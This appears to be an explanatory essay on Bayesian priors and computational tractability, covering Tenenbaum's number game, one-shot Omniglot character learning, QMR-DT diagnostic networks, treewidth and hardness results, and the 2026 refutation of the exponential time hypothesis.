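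"Powers of two except 32" also fits the examples. It has only five members, so its likelihood is (6/5)⁴ ≈ 2.1 times that of "powers of two".

| Examples seen | "Powers of two" against "even numbers" | "Powers of two except 32" against "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 69 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 579 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 4 | 4,823 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

The set containing only the four examples has the highest likelihood, about 5.1 times that of "powers of two", so a learner who used likelihood alone would never accept a number it hadn't already seen. Only the prior can favour "powers of two" over these alternatives. For "powers of two" to be 10 times as probable as "powers of two except 32" after four examples, its prior has to be about 21 times as high.

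Giving every possible set the same prior doesn't help. After the four examples, a learner with that prior would give 32, 87 and every other unseen number the same probability of being in the set, about 0.48.

Tenenbaum's prior is far more selective. It covers 5,083 sets, of which 5,050 are intervals, such as "16 to 23". The other 33 are mathematical: odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers with the same last digit. Tenenbaum splits half of the prior probability equally among the mathematical sets and spreads the other half over the intervals, giving more to those of medium size. He chose these two kinds of set because both had emerged from earlier analyses of which digits people consider similar, so the prior describes how people think about numbers, whether or not they are right to think that way.

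This prior reduces both the data and the computation needed. It gives almost every set a prior of zero, so a computer has to add up only 5,083 terms, which takes an instant, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. But the model can never learn the sets it excludes. If the program accepted the powers of two except 32, the likelihood ratio favouring that rule over "powers of two" would reach 38 to 1 after twenty examples. Tenenbaum's model would stay with "powers of two" however many examples it saw, while a person might start to wonder why 32 never came up.

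### How closely people follow the model

The model computes the probability that a new number fits the rule by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. After one example, many hypotheses still have substantial probability, so the predictions change gradually from number to number. When the examples are four powers of two, only one hypothesis has substantial probability, so the predictions are close to 0 or 1.

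Tenenbaum asked eight people to rate how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong to the same set as the examples. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, though they rated 17 somewhat higher than 87, and 8 higher than 9. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, their ratings were near 1 for powers of two and near 0 for everything else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple mathematical rule, the ratings fell with distance from the examples. The model, which had two adjustable numbers in its prior, accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the average ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74 percent, and a version that used only the smallest fitting set accounted for 47 percent. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found support for the principle in a varied collection of other datasets.

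Tenenbaum's model does less well on a much larger set of answers. Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi collected 272,700 yes-or-no judgements covering 255 sets of examples. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, tested the model on 51 of those sets. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the share of people who answered yes, which means they accounted for about 44 percent of the variation. A neural network trained first to imitate the model and then on human answers reached 0.81.

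Lake and his co-authors also tried to repair the Bayesian model. Fitting a separate prior for every hypothesis to the human answers raised the correlation only to 0.67. Fitting the likelihoods as well raised it to 0.78, so the prior weights were probably not the main problem. For instance, after the examples 66 and 78, the size principle favours "multiples of 6", which has 16 members, over "even numbers" by about 10 to 1. The model assigns a posterior of 0.53 to multiples of 6 and 0.05 to even numbers, but people mostly overlook the multiples of 6 or find them less convincing.

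Other analyses also suggest that people draw weaker conclusions from each example than the size principle implies. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues had AI agents write and test new models of the same judgements. The model that best predicted unseen answers treats each example as weaker evidence than an ideal Bayesian learner would. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) notes that people who have seen 16, 8, 2 and 64 still find it plausible that 24 belongs, although the probability is about 1 in 4,800 under Tenenbaum's model.

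Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, changed one part of the model at a time and measured how far its predictions diverged from people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version of the model | Divergence from people |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 |
| Using only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 |
| Using only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, without a prior | 0.66 |

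Removing the size principle slightly improved the fit, but removing the prior or the averaging over hypotheses made it much worse. Bazigaran and Sohn also gave the puzzle to o1-mini, an older OpenAI language model. Its answers were closest to those of the version without a prior, and after a single example it usually accepted only that number.

People who discount the examples may have good reason to. The size principle is correct only if the examples are random draws, so a player who suspects that the experimenter picked them to make a point should rely on it less. However, a modeller who can change the likelihood whenever the fit is poor may end up with a model that fits any data. Critics make the same charge about Bayesian models of perception.

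### The cost of a low prior

A general theorem bounds how much a low prior can increase a learner's log loss, which measures how badly the learner predicted each outcome. If the learner gave probability p to what happened, its log loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2, about 10 bits when p is 1/1000, and zero when p is 1.

Suppose hypothesis i has prior weight w(i) and gives probability μᵢ(x) to a whole sequence of outcomes x. A Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture of all the hypotheses, which gives the sequence the probability

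ξ(x) = Σᵢ w(i) μᵢ(x)

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive outcomes, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The total log loss on x is therefore −log₂ ξ(x) for the mixture and −log₂ μᵢ(x) for hypothesis i. No term in the sum above is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as the single term w(i) μᵢ(x). Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

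−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i)

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a proof that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log₂ of that hypothesis's prior weight. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1000, the excess is at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence is.

This bound holds for every individual sequence, even if none of the hypotheses is true, whereas Bayes-optimality concerns only the average loss under the prior. But the bound only compares the mixture with the hypotheses it contains, so if they all predict badly, the mixture may too. The bound is less reassuring for short sequences. Ten bits are negligible over ten thousand outcomes, but over ten yes-or-no outcomes they could amount to 1 bit each, which is as much as someone loses by guessing 50–50 every time.

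In a variant of the number game, the learner's loss depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the program accepts the powers of two, and someone goes through the numbers from 1 to 100, revealing whether the program accepts each one. Before each answer, the learner states a probability that the program accepts the number. Tenenbaum's prior gives "powers of two" a weight of 1/66, so a learner with that prior loses about 6 bits over all hundred answers. A learner with an equal prior on all 2¹⁰⁰ sets loses 100 bits, the same as guessing 50–50 for every number.

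Now suppose the program accepts the powers of two except 32. By the time the learner with Tenenbaum's prior reaches 32, "powers of two" is the only hypothesis left. The learner gives the true answer a probability of zero, so its log loss is infinite. If "powers of two except 32" had a prior weight of one millionth, the total loss would be at most about 20 bits, and taking that weight from the other hypotheses would barely reduce theirs. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, and at most a million of them can have a weight that large, because the weights can't add up to more than 1.

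A prior therefore has to favour some rules over others, as the no-free-lunch results imply, and the bound doesn't determine which ones. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which covers every computable pattern, relies on the same bound.

### Learning a character from one example

Even when a prior reduces the data a learner needs, the calculation may still be too large to carry out. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) worked on one such problem, recognising a handwritten character after seeing it once.

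The Omniglot dataset contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and scripts invented by television writers. Online participants copied the characters with a mouse or trackpad while a computer recorded their movements, producing 20 drawings of each character. In the main test, a person or model sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95 percent of the time.

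The researchers' model, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a short program for moving a pen. Its prior generates such programs in three steps:

1. Choose the number of strokes and the number of simple movements in each stroke.
2. Choose each movement from a library of 1,250, with probabilities that depend on the movement before it.
3. Choose where each stroke begins. It may begin partway along an earlier stroke (probability 0.50), at the end of one (0.11), at the start of one (0.05) or independently of the others (0.34).

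Running the program adds small variations in shape, size and position, as a person's hand would, and turns the pen's path into an image. The likelihood is the probability that this process produces exactly the observed pixels.

The researchers estimated most of the numbers in this prior from 964 characters in 30 alphabets and kept the other 20 alphabets for testing. The model therefore learned a new character from one example only after training on many other characters. In the coin example, three tosses could not show whether the prior was any good, but here the researchers could test the prior on unfamiliar alphabets. They still chose for themselves to describe characters as pen strokes.

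No computer could add up the probabilities of all these programs, because the number of ways to trace a figure grows exponentially with the number of lines in it. Lake and colleagues found that general-purpose Markov chain Monte Carlo was slow and tended to get stuck on one way of drawing the character, so they designed a search specifically for drawings. The search first thins the image to lines one pixel wide. It then traces the lines at random, with a bias toward going straight at junctions, until it has up to 150 candidate drawings. It divides the strokes into movements, scores the candidates with the prior and keeps the best five. It adjusts these five to fit the image more closely and samples small variations of each. To classify a second image, the model measures how well the five programs can reproduce it.

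Five candidates are a rough substitute for the full posterior. With exact inference, explaining the second image from the first would give the same result as combining explanations in both directions, but with the approximation, combining them worked better. When the model drew new examples of a character, the researchers weighted its candidates by rank instead of posterior weight, because it would otherwise have used the best candidate almost every time. The model is therefore not Bayes-optimal even under its own prior.

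Nevertheless, it made about as few errors as people and far fewer than the neural networks of the time:

| | Errors after training on 30 alphabets | Errors after training on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People (no training) | 4.5% | – |
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Siamese network (trained to judge whether two images match) | 8.0% | – |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
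| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% | – |

The test had only 400 trials, so the difference between the model and people is about five errors. People also answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so they could probably have done better. The model's advantage over the networks is clearer, especially after training on five alphabets, when the model's error rate hardly rose and the convolutional network's rose by almost ten percentage points. Lake and colleagues also tested weakened versions of the model. Allowing only one stroke per character raised the error rate to 14.0 percent, and allowing three times the normal variation between drawings of the same character raised it to 11.0 percent.

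Besides classification, there were four other Omniglot tasks: drawing new examples of a character, working out the strokes behind an image, inventing a character for a given alphabet, and inventing one freely. Human judges tried to tell the model's work from people's, and guessing would have made them right 50 percent of the time. They were right 52 percent of the time for new examples, 59 percent for strokes, 49 percent for characters in a given alphabet, and 51 percent for free inventions.

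### What happened to the Omniglot tasks

Researchers soon reported much lower error rates with neural networks, but often on an easier test. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, found that many researchers had drawn the 20 characters from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. Researchers had also added rotated copies of the training characters as if they were new ones. Tested this way, prototypical networks, a popular method, had an error rate of 4.0 percent. On the original test, their error rate was 13.7 percent, or 30.1 percent after training on only five alphabets. Nobody had tried a new method on all five tasks. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) reported results on four of them with a single model and left the fifth, inventing characters for a given alphabet, for later work.

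Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, trained a neural network that outperformed both people and Bayesian program learning on the original classification test. The network compares two images part by part. Its error rate was 2.5 percent without rotated copies. It made no errors when it could match all 20 test images to the 20 examples at once, which is an easier problem because each match rules out others.

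Trained on only five alphabets without rotated copies, the network had an error rate of 21 percent, five times that of Bayesian program learning. Adding rotated copies reduced it to 4.9 percent, so a simple assumption about which shapes could be characters made up for most of the missing alphabets. When Polis and Ilin gave their network recorded pen paths instead of images, its error rate was 55 percent after training on five alphabets without rotated copies, so access to pen movements doesn't by itself explain the Bayesian model's advantage.

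*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) presents a method that learns a character from a single example, with no training on other alphabets. The method produces convincing new characters, and the paper describes its classification performance as "good (albeit not excellent)". The method still has an inductive bias, because it represents a character by the arrangement of its parts, but nobody had to estimate that bias from 30 alphabets.

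Omniglot is now mainly a small benchmark for classification. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) uses it to compare networks, and cites a 2022 method that gets 98.7 percent right when choosing among 20 characters after one example of each. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) merges the original training and test alphabets and splits the characters again, leaving 1,298 for training. Its results therefore can't show whether neural networks have caught up with Bayesian program learning on the harder version, which has five training alphabets and no rotated copies.

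## Diagnosing diseases in a network of causes

Bayesian program learning needed a search designed for pen strokes to recognise characters. Medical diagnosis poses a more general version of the same computational problem, and complexity theorists have worked out in some detail when it is feasible to solve.

In 1991, Michael Shwe and colleagues published QMR-DT, a probabilistic version of a large knowledge base for internal medicine. It connects roughly 600 diseases with 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and laboratory results. A patient may have any combination of diseases, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible hypotheses, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. A doctor enters the findings and wants the posterior probability of each disease.

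### A prior in the form of a network

QMR-DT is a Bayesian network, which is a compact way of writing down a prior over many variables at once. An arrow runs from each direct cause to each of its effects, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of its parents. The probability of a complete description of the patient is the product of one entry from each table:

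P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

If twenty yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the network needs 39 probabilities, while a table of all combinations would need more than a million.

QMR-DT has two layers, with arrows only from diseases to findings. Its prior treats the diseases as independent. Its likelihood is a noisy-OR, in which each disease the patient has gets an independent chance to produce a finding, and the finding also has a small chance of appearing for some other reason. A finding with 100 possible causes then needs 101 numbers instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

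Suppose two diseases can cause a fever. Disease A has a prior of 0.05 and produces a fever with probability 0.8. Disease B has a prior of 0.02 and produces one with probability 0.9. Something else produces a fever with probability 0.01. If a patient has a fever, the probability of A rises to 0.60 and that of B to 0.27. If a test then confirms B, the probability of A drops to 0.054, almost back to its prior. Statisticians call this explaining away. The diseases were independent in the prior, but observing the fever makes them dependent, so a computer can no longer treat each disease separately.

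### Adding up one variable at a time

Suppose we want the probability that the last variable in the chain of twenty is true. The direct method multiplies out all 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and adds up those in which the last variable is true. Variable elimination starts from the other end and removes one variable at a time:

P(x₂) = Σ P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₁), summed over the values of x₁

This takes four multiplications and leaves two numbers, the probabilities that x₂ is true and that it is false. The first variable is no longer needed. Reaching the end of the chain takes nineteen such steps, or 76 multiplications.

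The order of elimination can greatly affect the amount of computation. Suppose one disease has twenty possible findings, and we want the probability of one of them. Removing the other nineteen findings first takes very little computation, because the probabilities in each of their tables add up to 1, whereas removing the disease first creates a table over all twenty findings with about a million entries.

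Treewidth measures how large the tables have to get under the best possible order. To define it, draw a line between any two parents that share an effect, and then remove the arrowheads. Next, put the variables into overlapping groups, called bags, and connect the bags in a tree. The arrangement has to meet three conditions:

- Every variable appears in at least one bag.
- The two ends of every line appear together in some bag.
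- The bags that contain any given variable form a connected part of the tree.

The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. A chain has treewidth 1, a square grid with g variables on each side has treewidth g, and a network of n variables with a line between every pair has treewidth n − 1.

The computer makes one table per bag, with an entry for every combination of values of the variables in that bag. For yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, a table has at most 2^(w+1) entries. The tree needs no more than n bags, so the total is at most n × 2^(w+1), which is exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the network. The third condition makes this possible because once the computer leaves the last bag that contains a variable, it never needs that variable again and can sum it out.

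| Treewidth | Table entries for 1,000 yes-or-no variables |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 2 million |
| 30 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 50 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

According to Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, people who build networks know about this and usually follow a rule of thumb of giving each variable few parents. The rule helps but doesn't guarantee low treewidth. In a 30-by-30 grid of variables where arrows run only rightwards and downwards, no variable has more than two parents, yet the treewidth is at least 30. Low treewidth is also uncommon among networks drawn at random. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) cites, as its starting point, the result that once a random graph has enough lines per variable, its treewidth almost surely grows in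 proportion to the number of variables.

### Present and absent findings in QMR-DT

By this measure QMR-DT looks hopeless. A finding with 100 possible causes puts a line between every two of those diseases, so the treewidth is at least 100. The noisy-OR form allows a shortcut, however. Let rᵢⱼ be the chance that disease j fails to produce finding i, and let ℓᵢ be the chance that nothing else produces it. Then

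P(finding i absent | diseases) = ℓᵢ × (product of rᵢⱼ over the diseases present)

This expression has one factor per disease. An absent finding therefore changes the probability of each disease separately, and the diseases stay independent. A finding that is present has a probability of 1 minus this product, which doesn't split in the same way. David Heckerman's Quickscore algorithm, from 1989, gets round this by multiplying out the brackets. If a and b are the probabilities that two findings are absent, the probability that both are present is

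(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab

Each of the four terms splits into one factor per disease. With m present findings there are 2^m terms, or about a thousand for ten findings and a billion for thirty. Absent findings add hardly any work, even when there are many of them.

Quickscore depends on the diseases being independent in the prior and on the likelihood being noisy-OR. It takes the same time whether the prior makes a disease common or rare. As with the Gittins index, the prior helps through its structure. A doctor might assume independence for convenience, even though real diseases often occur together.

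### A puzzle inside a network

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. Kwisthout and colleagues show why by encoding constraint satisfaction problems in a network. Each rule in these problems lists the pairs of values that two variables may take together. Timetabling and map colouring are examples, and the general problem is NP-hard.

Their example has four variables, each with the value a, b or c, and four rules:

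| Variables | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | (a,a), (b,a) |
| X₁, X₄ | (a,a), (a,b), (b,a), (c,a) |
| X₂, X₃ | (a,b), (b,a), (b,c), (c,b) |
| X₃, X₄ | (b,a), (b,b) |

The following steps turn the puzzle into a question about probability:

1. Create a variable without parents for each of X₁ to X₄, and give each value a probability of 1/3.
2. For each rule, add a yes-or-no variable whose parents are the two variables in the rule. It is "yes" with probability 1 if the rule permits their values and with probability 0 otherwise.
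3. Combine the rule variables through a series of "and" variables, each of which is "yes" only if all its parents are. The series ends in one variable, A.
4. Ask whether the probability that A is "yes" is above zero.

Every assignment of values to X₁, X₂, X₃ and X₄ has probability 1/81. The probability that A is "yes" is positive if at least one assignment obeys all the rules, and zero otherwise. In the example, X₂ must be a and X₃ must be b, which leaves three solutions, so the probability is 3/81, or about 0.037. A tractable method for the last step would solve every such puzzle, and therefore every problem in NP.

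If A had all the rule variables as parents in the third step, its table would double in size with each extra rule. Kwisthout and colleagues instead place the "and" variables along a tree of bags, and prove that the finished network's treewidth is at most three higher than the puzzle's. The reduction therefore doesn't make inference hard by turning a puzzle of low treewidth into a network of high treewidth.

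The answer to the question in step 4 depends only on which cases the network excludes. Suppose the prior for X₁ gives c a probability of 0.98 and gives a and b 0.01 each. No solution has X₁ = c, so this prior strongly favours the wrong value. The probability that A is "yes" falls from 0.037 to 0.001 but stays above zero. Any other prior that gives every value of X₁ to X₄ some probability leads to the same answer. To make this question easier in the worst case, a prior would therefore have to rule out some hypotheses rather than merely favour others.

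In the number game, Tenenbaum's prior reduced the computation by ruling out sets, because he could list the 5,083 that remained. But a network rules out cases without listing the ones that remain, and the entire problem may be to find one of them.

Computing the exact probability is harder still, because it amounts to counting solutions. Such counting problems form a class called #P. Kwisthout and colleagues credit Dan Roth with proving in 1996 that a variant of inference is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in that class. Exact computation can be this hard even when it is easy to tell that the probability is above zero. Suppose a network has the two layers of QMR-DT, and each finding has two possible causes. Each disease has a prior of 1/2 and always produces its findings, which never occur otherwise. The probability that all the findings are present is above zero, because a patient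 with every disease would have them all. Its exact value is the share of disease combinations that include a cause of every finding, and Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting such combinations is #P-complete.

### Whether approximation helps

A doctor doesn't need a posterior accurate to six decimal places, so an approximation might be enough. Approximation is easy before any observations are made. A computer can randomly draw values for the causes, then for their effects, and count how often an event occurs. About 18,000 runs give the event's probability to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, however large the network. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because such a coarse estimate can't distinguish a probability of zero from one in a billion.

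Observations can make estimation much harder. If the computer keeps only the runs that match the patient's findings, and that combination occurs once in a billion runs, it discards almost all of them. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P equals NP, no tractable deterministic method can estimate posterior probabilities in every network to within a fixed error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 already guarantees an error of at most 0.5. They proved a similar result for methods that use random numbers, under a slightly stronger assumption.

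We can show why by adding to the puzzle a false alarm with probability one in a million and a bell that rings if either A is "yes" or the false alarm occurs. Suppose the bell rings. If the puzzle has no solution, the false alarm must have occurred, so its posterior probability is 1. With the three solutions in the example, that probability is about 0.00003. An estimate with any error below 0.5 would therefore be enough to determine whether the puzzle has a solution. For larger puzzles, the false alarm has to be far less likely than a single solution, so the construction needs probabilities extremely close to zero.

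This result matters in cognitive science, where many researchers model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference. Some, including Nick Chater, Adam Sanborn and their co-authors, acknowledged that exact inference was intractable and suggested that the mind approximates it. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) objected that approximation alone can't guarantee tractability. Their example is the most probable explanation, which is the most probable assignment of true or false to every hypothesis given the evidence. Earlier researchers had proved that finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding an assignment whose probability is close to the highest. Even finding an explanation whose posterior probability is at least q is NP-hard, for any q between 0 and 1.

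Modellers reply that their sampling algorithms often run quickly and give good answers. In their letter, Kwisthout and colleagues accept this, but argue that the algorithms do well because the problems modellers have tried belong to an easier subset, on which the calculation is tractable. They want modellers to identify that subset and show that the problems people solve fall within it. They aren't arguing against Bayesian models, and they expect that researchers can make many of them tractable in this way.

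Both sides can be right, since NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases. But the letter shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that the mind performs approximate Bayesian inference. They also have to explain what is special about the problems the mind faces, because appealing to approximation doesn't explain it.

### Conditions that make inference tractable

Low treewidth is the best-understood condition. It makes both exact inference and finding the most probable explanation tractable, whatever the probabilities in the tables. The treewidth w can grow with the number of variables n, since n × 2^(w+1) is still polynomial in n if w grows no faster than log n.

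Another condition concerns the numbers. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that approximation becomes tractable when no conditional probability is extreme and there are only a few observations. Their method is a variant of likelihood weighting, in which the computer fixes the observed variables at their observed values, draws the others at random, and weights each run by the probability it gives to the observations. Suppose that, whatever the values of its parents, each observed finding has a probability between l and u. With k findings, every weight lies between lᵏ and uᵏ. A standard sampling bound then shows that the following number of runs is enough to estimate the probability of the findings to within a proportion ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ:

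runs = (4/ε²) × ln(2/δ) × (u/l)ᵏ

A posterior probability is the ratio of two such estimates. For an error of 10 percent, a failure chance of 5 percent, and probabilities between 0.05 and 0.5, three findings need about 1.5 million runs and ten need 15 trillion. To keep the number of runs manageable, u/l has to stay bounded and k can't grow faster than the logarithm of the network's size. A prior that excludes nothing keeps u/l bounded, but a patient with many findings makes k too large. The formula gives enough runs to guarantee the accuracy, though, and sampling may succeed with far fewer on a particular patient.

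Finding the best explanation can also be tractable when that explanation is highly probable. Hans Bodlaender, Frank van den Eijkhof and Linda van der Gaag described a method for this case in 2002. Suppose the best explanation and the observations together have a probability of at least q. A computer can build explanations one variable at a time, starting with the causes, and drop any partial explanation whose probability falls below q. Partial explanations of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and no more than 1/q of them can remain at any step. The running time is therefore at most polynomial in the size of the network if 1/q is.

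This method can fail even when the posterior is high, because it also depends on the joint probability of the solution and the evidence. If a puzzle has one solution among 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the learner knows that all the rules hold, the solution has a posterior of 1. But the joint probability of the solution and the rules holding is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the computer could drop almost nothing.

A prior that only favours some hypotheses does help here. Suppose each of 600 diseases has a prior of 0.001, and a patient has ten findings, each of which one particular disease would produce with probability 0.3. The joint probability of that disease alone and the ten findings is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. Any three diseases together have a prior of only 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and accounting for the findings can only lower that, so no combination of three or more can be the best explanation. The computer therefore has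 to score 180,301 combinations instead of 2⁶⁰⁰. If it took five diseases together to explain the findings, the computer would have to consider more than 600 billion combinations. The prior saves computation only if it suits the patient, just as it saved data only if it suited the coin.

### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag wanted to show that low treewidth is necessary for efficient inference, as well as sufficient. Their theorem concerns a method that answers the above-zero question for arbitrary networks. Let G be the network's graph after the arrowheads have gone, w its treewidth, and S the length of the network's description. If the method runs in time

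f(G) × S^o(w / log w)

for some computable function f, then the exponential time hypothesis is false. The small o means that the exponent grows more slowly than w / log w. The theorem combines their reduction with a result that Dániel Marx had proved for constraint satisfaction in 2007. If the hypothesis had been true, the exponent in the running time would have had to grow almost in proportion to the treewidth.

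This is the hypothesis about 3-SAT that OpenAI refuted in October 2026. Anthropic refuted it independently. Computational Complexity gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for a formula with n variables, as a polynomial multiplied by

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The algorithm also counts the solutions, as does the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human input. Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

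Under the 2010 theorem, which is still correct, a faster method would refute the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is false, so the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe that a faster method is impossible. This doesn't mean that one exists. The conclusions that researchers drew from the hypothesis may still be true, as Computational Complexity points out, but they need another argument.

Cooper's result and the #P-hardness of inference do not depend on the hypothesis. Both rest on reductions like the puzzle above, so a tractable method for exact inference would prove that P equals NP. Assuming P ≠ NP is also enough to show that no polynomial-time method handles every network of high treewidth, because adding a large, unconnected grid to a hard network raises its treewidth without making inference easier.

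That argument leaves open whether inference is easy on some special family of high-treewidth networks. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha had studied this question two years before Kwisthout and colleagues, in *Complexity of inference in graphical models* (2008). They considered the graph on which inference is easiest at each treewidth, and required the method to work for any numbers in the tables. They found that the running time on these graphs grows faster than any polynomial in the treewidth, even for yes-or-no variables.

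The proof moves a hard problem into the supposedly easy graph. A graph is a minor of another if one can obtain it by deleting points and lines and by merging neighbouring points. Inference on a minor is never harder than on the original graph, because suitable numbers can make a line irrelevant or force two neighbours to be equal. The steps are then as follows:

1. Start with an NP-hard inference problem on a planar graph, one that can lie flat without crossing lines.
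2. Embed it in a square grid that is not much larger, since every planar graph is a minor of such a grid.
3. Embed the grid in the supposedly easy graph, since every graph of sufficiently high treewidth has the grid as a minor.

A fast method for the easy graph would therefore solve the hard problem. In 2008, the best proven bound on how high "sufficiently high" had to be was exponential in g⁵ for a grid with side g, which would have made the last step useless. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore assumed that a polynomial bound holds, an assumption they called the grid-minor hypothesis. They also assumed that no family of polynomial-size circuits solves all NP problems, which is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

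Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy later proved the grid-minor hypothesis, with a bound of about g⁹⁸. Faenza, Muñoz and Pokutta (2018), in *New Limits of Treewidth-based Tractability in Optimization*, point out that the proof also provides an algorithm for finding the grid. This algorithm allows the assumption about circuits to be replaced with the more familiar one that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves every NP problem. They extend the argument to optimisation, where it holds even if the solver may violate each constraint slightly. So the main conclusion of 2008 needs no form of the exponential time hypothesis, though Chandrasekaran and colleagues used one for their more precise bounds.

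| Result | What it assumes | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference is NP-hard and #P-hard | Nothing | Stands |
| Running time on arbitrary networks has an exponent of at least about w / log w (Kwisthout and colleagues) | Exponential time hypothesis | No longer supported |
| No family of high-treewidth graphs is easy for all tables (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | NP problems are hard even for randomised methods or circuits | Stands |
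| On planar graphs, running time is exponential in √w (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | Exponential time hypothesis | No longer supported |

Researchers may recover some of the lost precision from a weaker assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, this means that no algorithm can find k mutual friends among n people in f(k) times a fixed power of n steps, for any function f. Trying every group takes about nᵏ steps. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, surveys earlier bounds that hold under this assumption and proves seven more. In 2007, Martin Grohe used the same assumption to show that constraint satisfaction on a family of graphs is tractable only if the family has bounded treewidth. His result allows variables with any number of values, so it applies less directly to yes-or-no diseases.

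OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing for people who use diagnostic networks. Programs for exact inference still rely on low treewidth for speed, and Szeider's calculation already ruled out any practical use of the algorithm. Its improvement grows so slowly that, ignoring the hidden constant, the exponent in the running time for a million variables is still 97 percent of n. Reductions from other problems to 3-SAT also tend to add many variables, which cancels the gain. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

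### Choosing an action without computing the posterior

A doctor needs to choose a treatment, and might find the best one without knowing the exact posterior. If treatment A is clearly better than treatment B, rough probabilities are enough to choose between them. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studied whether choosing the best action is easier than computing the posterior.

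In Liu's model, the possible states, the actions, their utilities and the prior are all fixed, and there may be as few as two states and two actions. Only the source of information varies. The decision maker receives a signal, such as a test result, and a complete description of the process that produced it, in the form of a circuit with random inputs. The likelihoods are not given, so the decision maker has to work them out from the circuit.

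If one action is best in every state, the decision maker can always take it. Liu proved that in every other case no tractable method makes the Bayes-optimal choice after every signal, unless P equals PP. PP is a class of problems about majorities, such as whether more than half of all possible inputs satisfy a formula. The proof uses a test whose result moves the posterior to one side of the boundary between two actions if a majority of inputs satisfy the formula, and to the other side if not. Any method that chooses the right action therefore also solves the majority problem. The result holds even when there are only two possible signals.

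Settling for a nearly optimal action helps less than one might expect. Suppose a patient is either sick or healthy, and the utilities are these:

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 |
| Wait | 2 | 10 |

A policy of always treating guarantees at least 60 percent of the best achievable utility, whatever the signal. Liu proved that, if P ≠ NP, no tractable deterministic method can guarantee more than 60 percent for every test and every signal. In general, this limit is the best guarantee achievable without using the signal.

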